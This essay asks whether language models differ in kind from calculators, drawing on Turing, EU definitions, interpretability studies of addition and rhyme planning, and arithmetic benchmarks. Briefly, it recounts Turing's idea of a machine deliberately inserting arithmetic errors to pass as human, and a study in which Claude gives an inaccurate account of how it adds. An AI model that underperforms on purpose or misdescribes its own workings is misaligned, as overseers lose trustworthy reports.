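# The calculator and the poet: do general-purpose AI systems differ in kind from narrow tools?

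## What does the comparison of a calculator with a poet claim about AI?

The comparison of a calculator with a poet is a common argument about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI). A calculator adds and multiplies better than any person, but nobody expects next year's model to write a poem. People who use the comparison think AI is like the calculator. They accept that it will get faster and more accurate, but deny that this could ever give it different kinds of abilities. Poetry represents those abilities, often originality or understanding. The usual reply is that a calculator is a poor comparison because developers build current AI systems to adapt to many tasks. Some people go further and claim that a general intelligence could in principle answer any question that has an answer.

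The comparison has no known inventor and its wording varies, so it helps to write out both sides in full before testing either.

### The argument in steps

1. A calculator does one thing, arithmetic.
2. Improving a calculator yields only more of that thing, such as quicker sums or longer numbers.
3. An AI system is a machine of the same sort as a calculator.
4. Therefore no improvement will give an AI system abilities of another sort, such as the ability to write poetry.

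Premise 1 is clearly true of the pocket calculator. Premise 2 is less certain because it depends on what counts as an improvement. A calculator with a faster chip is still a calculator. But if engineers add a large memory and let the owner load any program, they have arguably made something else from the same kind of parts. Premise 2 therefore raises the question of whether being able to run any program sets a machine apart from a tool with one job.

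The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The obvious test is whether a language model, the kind of AI that writes text, is a kind of calculator, as the slogan "a calculator for words" has it. But "the same sort" also needs defining. A calculator and a chatbot both run on electronic circuits that do arithmetic, but machines with the same parts can do very different things. Alan Turing made a similar point about computers and nervous systems in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Both use electricity, but he thought this "only a very superficial similarity" and advised looking for mathematical analogies of function instead. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to name a likeness that bears on poetry. Critics usually claim a difference in kind, meaning a property that one machine has and the other lacks, although a large enough difference in degree might also defeat the premise.

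The conclusion can be checked more directly. If today's systems already write competent poems, at least one of the premises is false, even if nobody can tell which.

Turing also suggested why arguments of this form persuade people. A man has seen thousands of machines in his life, he wrote, each with a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, so he naturally concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared him to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He thought many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage capacity of the machines they had seen. His explanation doesn't refute their conclusion, since a conclusion drawn from a poor sample can still be true, but it raises the question of whether simple tools are a fair sample of machines.

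### The reply in steps

5. The makers of a general-purpose AI system build it to adapt to many tasks, including some that they did not plan for.
6. Therefore the limits of a calculator are no guide to the limits of such a system.
7. A general-purpose system is, or could become, a general intelligence.
8. A general intelligence can find the answer to any question that has one.
9. Therefore no question that has an answer is out of AI's reach in principle.

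It seems important to separate the modest part of this reply (steps 5 and 6) from the bold part (steps 7 to 9), because a person can accept one and reject the other. The modest part only blocks the original argument. It does not show that AI can write a poem, since a tool can have many uses, as a Swiss Army knife does, without being able to write one. To show that, one has to look at what particular systems do.

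Steps 7 and 8, the bold part of the argument, need more support. Step 7 depends on what general intelligence is and, since humans are the usual example of it, on whether human intelligence is itself general. Step 8 is the most ambitious claim on either side, and whether it is true depends heavily on what it means for a question to "have" an answer.

There is also a gap between step 9 and the poet. A sum has one correct answer, but a request for a sonnet has either no correct answer or many acceptable ones, so even if step 8 were true, it would not obviously cover poetry. The reply needs a further premise, perhaps that writing a good poem amounts to finding a text that competent readers would recognise as good, though some poets would object to that description of their work.

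### Narrow tools and general-purpose systems

A narrow tool is a system for one task or a small family of tasks, such as a calculator or a chess engine, a program that picks chess moves. Making such a tool can take a good deal of intelligence. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, gives the example of a rabbit-shaped chocolate mould. Carving a chocolate rabbit by hand takes knowledge of rabbits and control of a knife. With the mould, all the knowledge of rabbits is in the shape of the tin, which she thinks nobody would call artificial intelligence. She argues more generally that people can solve a problem with flexible intelligence in the moment or with an inflexible object that happens to fit it, and that the object becomes worth making once the problem comes up often enough. Calculators meet this condition because people need to do sums very often.

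Narrow systems can still be sophisticated. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses "narrow AI" for systems that developers train for a particular task or small set of tasks and have to retrain for new ones. He includes programs that play chess and Go better than any human. On his account, learning from data or experience, without explicit instructions for the task, distinguishes AI from other software, and both Go programs and chatbots learn this way. Comparing a calculator with a language model therefore mixes two differences, because the calculator is narrow and also follows rules that its makers wrote by hand. A Go program that learned its game is a better test of what generality adds, since it is narrow but doesn't follow handwritten rules for how to play well.

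The most widely backed definition of general-purpose AI systems is probably the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe these systems as programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do "a variety of tasks", whereas a specialised program serves only a single purpose or field. Examples include chatbots, image and video generators, some systems that control robots, and AI agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also distinguish a model, which is the trained network, from a system, which is one or more models together with the parts that make a usable product, such as a chat interface, filters and web access.

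Many of the best-known general-purpose systems rest on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. They usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. When the network makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve it, so the network picks up regularities that no programmer wrote down. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that if developers train a model on enough English Romantic poems from the 19th century, it can identify unfamiliar poems of that kind and write similar verse itself, though they do not discuss how good that verse is.

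It is less clear where the category ends. The same paper counts models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules, such as AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them, even though people don't use them for conversation. A model that learned to predict the structure of proteins can also help to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides (ring-shaped chains of amino acids). A biologist would count these as different tasks, but an outsider may see them as variations on one task, much as square roots and logarithms look like more arithmetic. The number of things a machine does therefore depends partly on who is counting, which is a difficulty for both sides because premise 1 and step 5 each rely on a count.

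The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, so it has to distinguish these models from others. Recital 97 lists two key characteristics of a general-purpose model, its generality and its capability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video. A company may still be unsure whether its own model qualifies. In July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which add a numerical criterion.

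According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large dataset.

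A chess engine fails this test however long its training lasted, because it produces moves. A speech transcription model is a harder case, because it produces text and its training could well pass the threshold. The Commission still excludes such models, along with models that only sharpen images, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). It can do so because the test is only indicative. A model may meet the test but lack "significant generality", or have it despite falling below the threshold. The guidelines are also not legally binding, as only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

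The molecule models would seem to fail this test, since their main output is neither language nor pictures, unless the Commission found them general enough on other grounds. Bengio and colleagues include them. The disagreement is not very surprising, because "a variety of tasks" and "significant generality" are both matters of degree. A regulator can accept that more easily than someone who defends step 6, because a system that is merely much less narrow than a calculator might still share some of the calculator's limits.

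General intelligence is a more demanding idea than general purpose. It means the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of unfamiliar domains, though people disagree about how wide. A system that performs a thousand tasks because its training covered them, but does badly on an unfamiliar one, would be general-purpose without being very intelligent in this sense. Aguirre objects to the common gloss "human-level AI" because it doesn't specify which humans or which of their capabilities. He prefers to treat generality as separate from how competent a system is and how independently it acts. If that is right, step 7 does not follow from step 5 and needs its own evidence.

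### What machines do, what they could do, and what counts as poetry

Someone who says that a machine will never write poetry may mean that current systems write it badly and show no sign of improving, that no possible machine could write it well, or that nothing a machine wrote would be real poetry, however good it looked on the page. People often switch between these claims within one conversation. A good poem from a current system would refute both claims about ability but would not affect the claim about real poetry. A bad poem would be some evidence about current systems but very little about possible ones. Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" in the imitation game, not how the computers of 1950 would perform.

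His paper came out of a dispute that already mixed all of these claims together. Gonçalves (2024) reconstructs the dispute from archives in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*. From 1946, the physicist Douglas Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the new machines could do only what their operators instructed. In a 1949 book on calculating machines, he quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026), an article on how loose language distorts thinking about AI, still cites Lovelace, along with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1887 called every reasoning machine "destitute of all originality".

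The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson introduced the sonnet into the dispute in a London lecture on 9 June 1949, which the *British Medical Journal* printed later that month as *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. Jefferson would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a chance fall of symbols. The machine also had to know that it had written the work. A machine could write a faultless sonnet and still fail Jefferson's condition, so his demand is more about what counts as thought than about what machines can produce.

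Turing answered in *The Times* two days later. He doubted that one could "draw the line about sonnets", and added that another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The two men met again that October at a seminar in Manchester. The surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, show them arguing about different questions. Turing stressed the importance of the universal machine, which can turn itself into any other machine. Jefferson would admit that the respiratory system is mechanical, but not that the mind is. He could have accepted all of Turing's remark, which concerns what a machine could do, and still denied that the mind is mechanical.

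In the 1950 paper Turing proposed the imitation game. In its best-known form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing gives some sample questions and answers. When asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the respondent replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." When then asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721.

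Turing does not comment on the slip or say in that passage whether a machine is answering. Several pages later, he explains that a machine playing the game would deliberately put mistakes into its arithmetic, because its "deadly accuracy" would otherwise give it away. If the respondent in the sample is a machine, the wrong total need not mean that it cannot add, and the refusal may not mean that it cannot write verse, since an ordinary person might plausibly type either answer.

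Turing also answered Jefferson's demand by imagining an examiner who questions a machine about a sonnet it has written. The examiner suggests replacing "a summer's day" with "a spring day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. If the machine could keep this up, Turing thought, Jefferson would hardly dismiss its answers as "an easy contrivance", his phrase for artificial signals of feeling. Keeping the objection would then mean holding that the only way to know that anybody thinks is to be that person, and Turing expected most people to give up the objection instead.

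*Can Machines Think*, an early reply in the journal *Philosophy* by a participant in the Manchester seminars, compares a machine that repeats "I feel toothache" with a person who says it. The paper argues that we would not attach the same significance to the machine's words and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. The gramophone comparison is the weaker part of this objection, because a record cannot answer an examiner's follow-up questions. The stronger part is that the words of a person in pain refer to a private experience, and a machine's fluent answers about scansion do not settle whether it has any such experience.

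Turing went further in private about what machines can do, as opposed to what they feel. Around June 1951 he wrote to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machine and brain can do would fail, and that he thought the difference "largely a quantitative matter". In the letter, which Gonçalves prints, he was less confident that anyone would ever build such a machine. He thought it would probably need immensely more storage than existed at the time, possibly more than people would ever have. He added that perhaps there would be enough storage but we "just won't find an appropriate programme".

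## Is a language model a kind of calculator?

Turing's last worry in that letter was that nobody would find the right program. Engineers don't have this problem with a pocket calculator, because they write its program themselves. Language model developers leave that work to training, which produces a network that can add and write verse to some degree, but they usually don't know how it does either. This is probably the most important difference between the two machines, and it means we can learn less about a language model's abilities from its design than we can about a calculator's.

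### How the two machines work

When someone types 36 + 59 into a pocket calculator, the machine stores each digit as a pattern of electrical states. Its circuits add 6 and 9 to get 15, keep the 5, and carry the 1 into the next column, and the display shows 95. An engineer chose each of these steps, and anyone with the circuit diagram can prove that they give the right sum for every pair of numbers that fits in the machine. Very long numbers overflow, and a cheap calculator may return 0.9999999 for three times a third, but these limits also follow from the design, so the maker can list them in the manual.

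The user also does part of the work. Guest (2025) points out in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that a person who adds with a calculator has to know which numbers to enter, which operation to choose and how to use the machine. The result is then "formally well-specified and verifiable", so another person or calculator can check it.

A language model's software first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. Some layers move information between positions in the text, so that the list for a pronoun can include information from the noun it stands for. Others process each position separately. Most of the computation is multiplying numbers by weights set during training and adding the results. At the end, the network produces one score for every token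 in its vocabulary.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The system picks one token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

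A calculator and a language model both run on arithmetic, and both normally do it correctly. Correct arithmetic is enough to make the calculator's answer right, but a language model can get every multiplication right and still output 85 for 36 + 59. The hardware ensures that the network applies its weights properly, but nobody specified that the weights must produce 95.

The range of inputs also differs. A calculator takes numbers and a few operations, while a language model takes any text, including text that doesn't make clear whether a sum is wanted. For much of that text, no design could guarantee a correct answer, because many different continuations are acceptable. Sums are an exception, and a chatbot can recover the guarantee for them by passing the numbers to an ordinary calculator program.

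### The dispute over "a calculator for words"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". He seems to have been thinking partly of public reactions, since he also recalled that people had wanted to ban calculators because pupils would cheat on their homework. The linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro (2025), in *Generative AI is not a ‘calculator for words’*, reports both remarks and makes five objections to the comparison:

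- Calculators do not make things up or persuade anyone. Dividing 888 by 8 gives 111 every time.
- Calculators raise no fundamental ethical dilemmas. Making ChatGPT involved workers in Kenya who sifted through traumatising material for a dollar or two an hour, and data centres compete with people for water.
- Calculators do not undermine autonomy by offering to make every decision for their users.
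- Calculators have no social or linguistic bias, whereas chatbots handle mainstream English well and often reword or mislabel other varieties.
- Calculators are not "everything machines". A chatbot can help to edit a novel, write code and draw up a psychological profile in one sitting.

Only the first and last of these objections are about what the machine can do. The rest concern how companies make it and what it does to people, and a narrow tool could share those faults, as when a program that only ranks job applicants is biased. Rodriguez Louro's main target is the impression of harmlessness, so this is not really a weakness in her article. She thinks the analogy suits the companies, since a neutral tool "needs no accountability". But someone could accept all five objections and still think of a language model as an unreliable calculator that accepts a much wider range of inputs.

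Eldin Milak, a lecturer at Curtin University, replied in The Conversation in September 2025 (republished by ScienceAlert). He agrees with much of the criticism but wants to keep the analogy. English speakers say "salt and pepper" and "strong tea", habitual combinations that linguists call collocations, and find "pepper and salt" or "powerful tea" odd because they seldom hear them. Milak argues that people calculate such patterns without noticing, and that language models have formalised the same sense of what "feels right". He still concludes that AI is "always just calculating", because a model can work out that "love" tends to appear with "I" and "you" but is not an "I" and doesn't understand love.

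The two parts of this reply are in some tension. If ordinary human speech is partly statistical, then working by statistics cannot be enough to rule out understanding. Milak therefore needs his further claim that these systems have no direct access to the knowledge, behaviour or emotions that people talk about. He may be right, but this claim is about what the calculations are connected to, and someone who accepts that a model calculates could still reject it.

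### How one model adds

Researchers can now look inside a language model and partly see how it does a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single artificial neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's neurons using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit" or a number that ends in 6.

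For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. The trace describes the imitation, not Claude, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or boosted the features inside Claude and checked whether the output changed as the trace predicted.

For 36 + 59, the trace contained two main paths. One estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other used a memorised table of single-digit sums to get from a 6 and a 9 to a sum that ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Many people also use a memorised table like this, but the trace showed no sign of the usual school method of carrying the 1.

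Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the paths were separate. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The new last digits are hard to explain fully, but the tens digit stayed the same both times, as expected if another path supplies the rough size of the answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method, including the carried 1, although a trace of this exchange showed the same active features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums in a different way. This also weakens one piece of Milak's evidence, a screenshot in which ChatGPT agrees that it uses statistical calculations. The statement may be true, but a model's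 description of its own workings is not good evidence for it.

Perhaps the most striking difference from a calculator is that the adding features were also active where nobody had written a sum. The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, a column of business costs and a list of academic references. One reference was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume came out around 1960. Volume 36 therefore belongs to 1995, and the feature helped to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 to 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A calculator relies on a person to notice that a problem calls for addition and press the key, whereas the network did this itself. The researchers leave it to future work to explain how.

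Other studies partly support this account. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already described model arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules, such as neurons that favour answers within a certain range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a more orderly method in three mid-sized models. These models represent numbers on a helix, where height tracks a number's size and angle tracks remainders, such as the last digit. They add by combining angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

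These may be two descriptions of one process, since height and angle look a lot like the rough-size and last-digit paths in Claude. But *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows multi-digit addition through the layers of the open model LLaMA-3-8B, sets out evidence for both algorithms and heuristics, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account as an open problem.

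Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The addition study is therefore good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but much weaker evidence that it fully explains how that model adds or that other models usually add the same way.

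### How models find a rhyme

Claude produces one token at a time, but it can represent possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

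They tested this by changing the features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected features for either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The earlier words in the line often changed to fit. After a line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some of the new lines made little sense, such as "who tried to be helpful and green" in a verse about a bot named Claude.

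The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

Three studies from 2026 tested how far the finding extends, with mixed results. The most favourable, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), used a simpler method to examine 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To push a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", the researchers took the average difference between its internal states after first lines of each type, then added that difference to its internal state at the end of a new first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as second lines rhymed without the intervention.

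Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in the line set up the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final rhyming word, then asked the model to complete what was left. It supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more cautious in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In the larger Qwen-3 models they tested, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme at the end of the second. But the new words in the middle of the second line fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. These models seem to settle on a rhyme sound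 early but do little to prepare for it.

Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over a shorter distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently, and it used features for "accountant" to produce the "an".

Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) got the most negative result, after trying Anthropic's type of intervention on four small open models, none above 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but not on the rhyming word. In one set of tests on a Gemma model, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched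 in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the finding holds, not a refutation, which seems right. Maar and colleagues had found pronounced effects at the line break in only two groups of larger models, while changes at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Small models may therefore keep information about the rhyme at that last word. Jacopin also reran their method and found that it affected rhyming but didn't control which word the model used.

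There is fairly strong evidence that some language models settle on a rhyme in advance. There is also good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku builds the whole line towards that rhyme, but the evidence for smaller models is disputed. If Hanna and Ameisen are right that planning increases with scale, the strongest current models probably do more of it, though none of these studies tested them.

### Does running on arithmetic limit a machine to what a calculator can do?

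Some people would reply that all of this is still arithmetic. The features, paths and planned rhymes consist of numbers that a chip multiplies and adds. A calculator does the same, so they would conclude that a language model can do only what a calculator can do.

The premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a limit on one part of a system doesn't necessarily apply to the whole. Suppose someone printed out the weights of a model with eight billion parameters and did its arithmetic on a pocket calculator. Each token would take about 16 billion operations, or some 500 years at one per second. Eventually, the person would end up with the same couplet about the rabbit. The calculator still couldn't write a couplet, because it only did each sum as the person entered it. The whole arrangement, including the weights and the order of the steps, produced the couplet.

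Roughly speaking, a neuron adds up the signals that reach it and fires if the total is high enough. No single neuron can write or understand a sonnet, but people, whose brains are made largely of neurons, can do both. Having neurons is not sufficient, since a roundworm has 302 of them and can do neither. Similarly, a description of a language model's parts does not settle whether the model understands anything.

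The word "arithmetic" also has two meanings here, the operations that the network runs on and the skill of doing sums. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, studied how that skill relates to grammar in five open models. For each task, they picked out the model's most influential internal connections, typically the top 2.5%, and tested whether these could support other tasks.

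The connections for sums written in digits worked much like those for sums written in words. But they worked poorly for grammar, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and the connections for grammar worked poorly for sums. Even finding the first step in 6 + 2 * 5 and finding the structure of a short sentence seemed to use separate connections, though the two problems are similar on paper. Kisako and colleagues note that, similarly, some patients with severely impaired grammar can still do arithmetic. They used only one method to find the connections, and they warn that low overlap does not prove strong independence. Still, the result suggests that a language model uses different parts to write sentences and do sums, although both parts run on multiplication and addition.

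### Why the mechanism still matters

Critics of language models can accept that being built from arithmetic does not settle whether a model is a kind of calculator. They can still argue that how a machine reaches its answers matters a great deal, even when the answers are right. A calculator deserves trust on a sum that nobody has tried before because its procedure covers every case. A language model may have an excellent record and still depend on partial rules that fail on cases nobody has tested.

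*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found such places in the open model Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it must work out the carry into each column before it writes the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry into the hundreds column is the whole part, 1.

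A calculator works with whole carries. The model appears to hold a noisy estimate of the continuous quantity, 1.51, and then in effect round it down. When the true value is 1.51, a little noise does no harm. When it is 0.98, the same noise can push the estimate above 1 and make the answer wrong by one. If δ is the part of the true value after the decimal point and σ is the typical size of the noise, the chance of such an error is

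Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. The formula then gives an error rate of about 34% at 0.98 and practically zero at 1.51. The errors they observed did cluster near whole numbers, and the formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in error rates.

The study covers only one small model and deals mainly with addition. But it supports the critics on an important point, because an average score would not show a user which sums the model is likely to get wrong. The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to correct some errors. They checked the model's internal estimate of the carry against its sum for the column, which raised the share of correct digits from 86% to nearly 90%.

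A mechanism can also set limits that no amount of training removes. Maar and colleagues quote an argument by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of work per token, and some problems need more. But a model that writes out intermediate steps gets another round of computation with every token, so this limit applies mainly when it answers immediately.

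The other reason to care about mechanism is that it bears on whether a machine understands anything. Guest argues that a close match between a machine's outputs and human behaviour is a poor guide to whether the machine has anything like human cognition, and that testing it with the methods of psychology assumes that it does. One of her examples is the alarm clock, which does the job of the knocker-upper, a person workers once paid to wake them. Nobody concludes that the clock knows when the shift starts. On this view, as on Jefferson's, a machine's ability to write a faultless sonnet would do little to settle whether it understands.

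This seems to be a good reason not to infer understanding from outputs alone. But it makes evidence about the model's internal workings more important, and not all of that evidence favours the critics. The model's false account of carrying the 1 is evidence that it doesn't know how it adds, but the "rabbit" features are evidence that it picks words with some regard to how the line will end. Someone who thinks language models cannot understand poetry would need to say what mechanisms like these lack, and "it only calculates" is too general to do that.

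## How well do today's systems calculate and write poems?

For several years, language models wrote passable verse on request but made mistakes in four-digit multiplication, which any working pocket calculator does correctly. Someone who thinks of AI as a calculator would have expected roughly the opposite. The strongest models have since become good at long arithmetic too, though they are slow and, unlike a calculator, not guaranteed to be right.

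### Multiplication without a calculator

The best-known evidence of earlier systems' weakness at arithmetic is *Faith and Fate*, a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues. In its tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

Models improved quickly at multiplication in one informal test. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tested 67 models on seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025 no model solved the last one. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven right on all five tries. The improvement on the hardest product is a little uncertain, because the software in the 2025 run had rounded the expected answer and could have marked a correct reply wrong. The answer may well also appear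 in training text, since the digits are such an obvious choice.

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) used random numbers instead, with 20 problems at each length. The larger models could write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning before giving an exact answer. The table shows how many of the 20 answers were correct when both numbers had the stated length.

| Model | Products, 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits | Sums, 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
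|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 16 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
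| Qwen3.5-27B | 15 | 14 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These October 2026 results make it hard to argue that language models cannot multiply. The top four models made no mistakes on products of any length tested. Most of the weaker models failed mainly because they ran out of tokens, which is different from not knowing how to multiply.

The remaining errors still differ from a calculator's. A calculator that cannot fit a number on its display shows an error or switches to a rounded form. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got a long sum wrong, they gave a complete answer that looked like a correct one. Some of these answers had a single wrong digit and others had hundreds. A score of 20 out of 20 also does not show that a model is always right, since one that fails one such problem in 20 on average would still get a full score more than a third of the time.

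### Why long multiplication is hard for a language model

In the units column of 47 × 36, 7 × 6 = 42, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 4. The tens column needs two products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3, which add up to 45. Adding the carry makes 49, so the next digit is 9 and the carry is again 4. In the hundreds column, 4 × 3 plus the carry gives 16, so the answer is 1692.

In general, number the digits of the two factors from the right as a_0, a_1, … and b_0, b_1, …. Column k of the answer then depends on the sum

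s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

If r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to the right, the digit in column k is the remainder when s_k + r_(k−1) is divided by 10, and the new carry is the whole part of the quotient. The middle columns have the most pairs. Each digit can also depend on every column to its right, which is awkward for a model that writes its answer from left to right. To write the 1 in 1692, it needs at least a rough estimate of the whole product.

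Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in very small networks in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* A two-layer network trained in the ordinary way on four-digit multiplications got less than 1% of them right. It learned the digits near both ends of the answer but never the middle ones, and a 12-layer network did no better. The researchers then trained another two-layer network on examples with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed the steps until only the question and answer were left. This network got 100% right without writing any steps, which shows that a network this small can represent a correct method, although ordinary training did not produce one.

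Errors also accumulate. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, give a simple model in which each operation on digits fails independently with probability p, so a calculation with N operations is correct with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 products of single digits, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. If p were 1%, a system would get about 85% of the short problems right but only 2% of the long ones, even before counting the additions. In tests of several model families, Balter and colleagues found that accuracy often came close to zero on problems about as hard as multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models read the numbers almost perfectly in text, images and speech, so the errors came mostly from the calculation.

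Small models still multiply badly when they have to answer at once. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five of them nearly 17,000 multiplications and allowed no working. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right with two-digit numbers, 2.6% with three-digit numbers and 0.8% when one number had three digits and the other four. The mistakes followed patterns. Qwen3.5-2B was off by about 1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time. This fits the evidence that models work out the rough size of an answer separately from its exact digits. However, the odd-or-even pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models.

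### Writing out the steps or using a calculator

A model that writes out its working can store intermediate results in the text, which helps it calculate much more accurately. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on multiplication with its reasoning at the maximum setting and 14.2% at the minimum. But models that reasoned at length used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not verify that the commercial systems complied, so they treat the scores as upper bounds.

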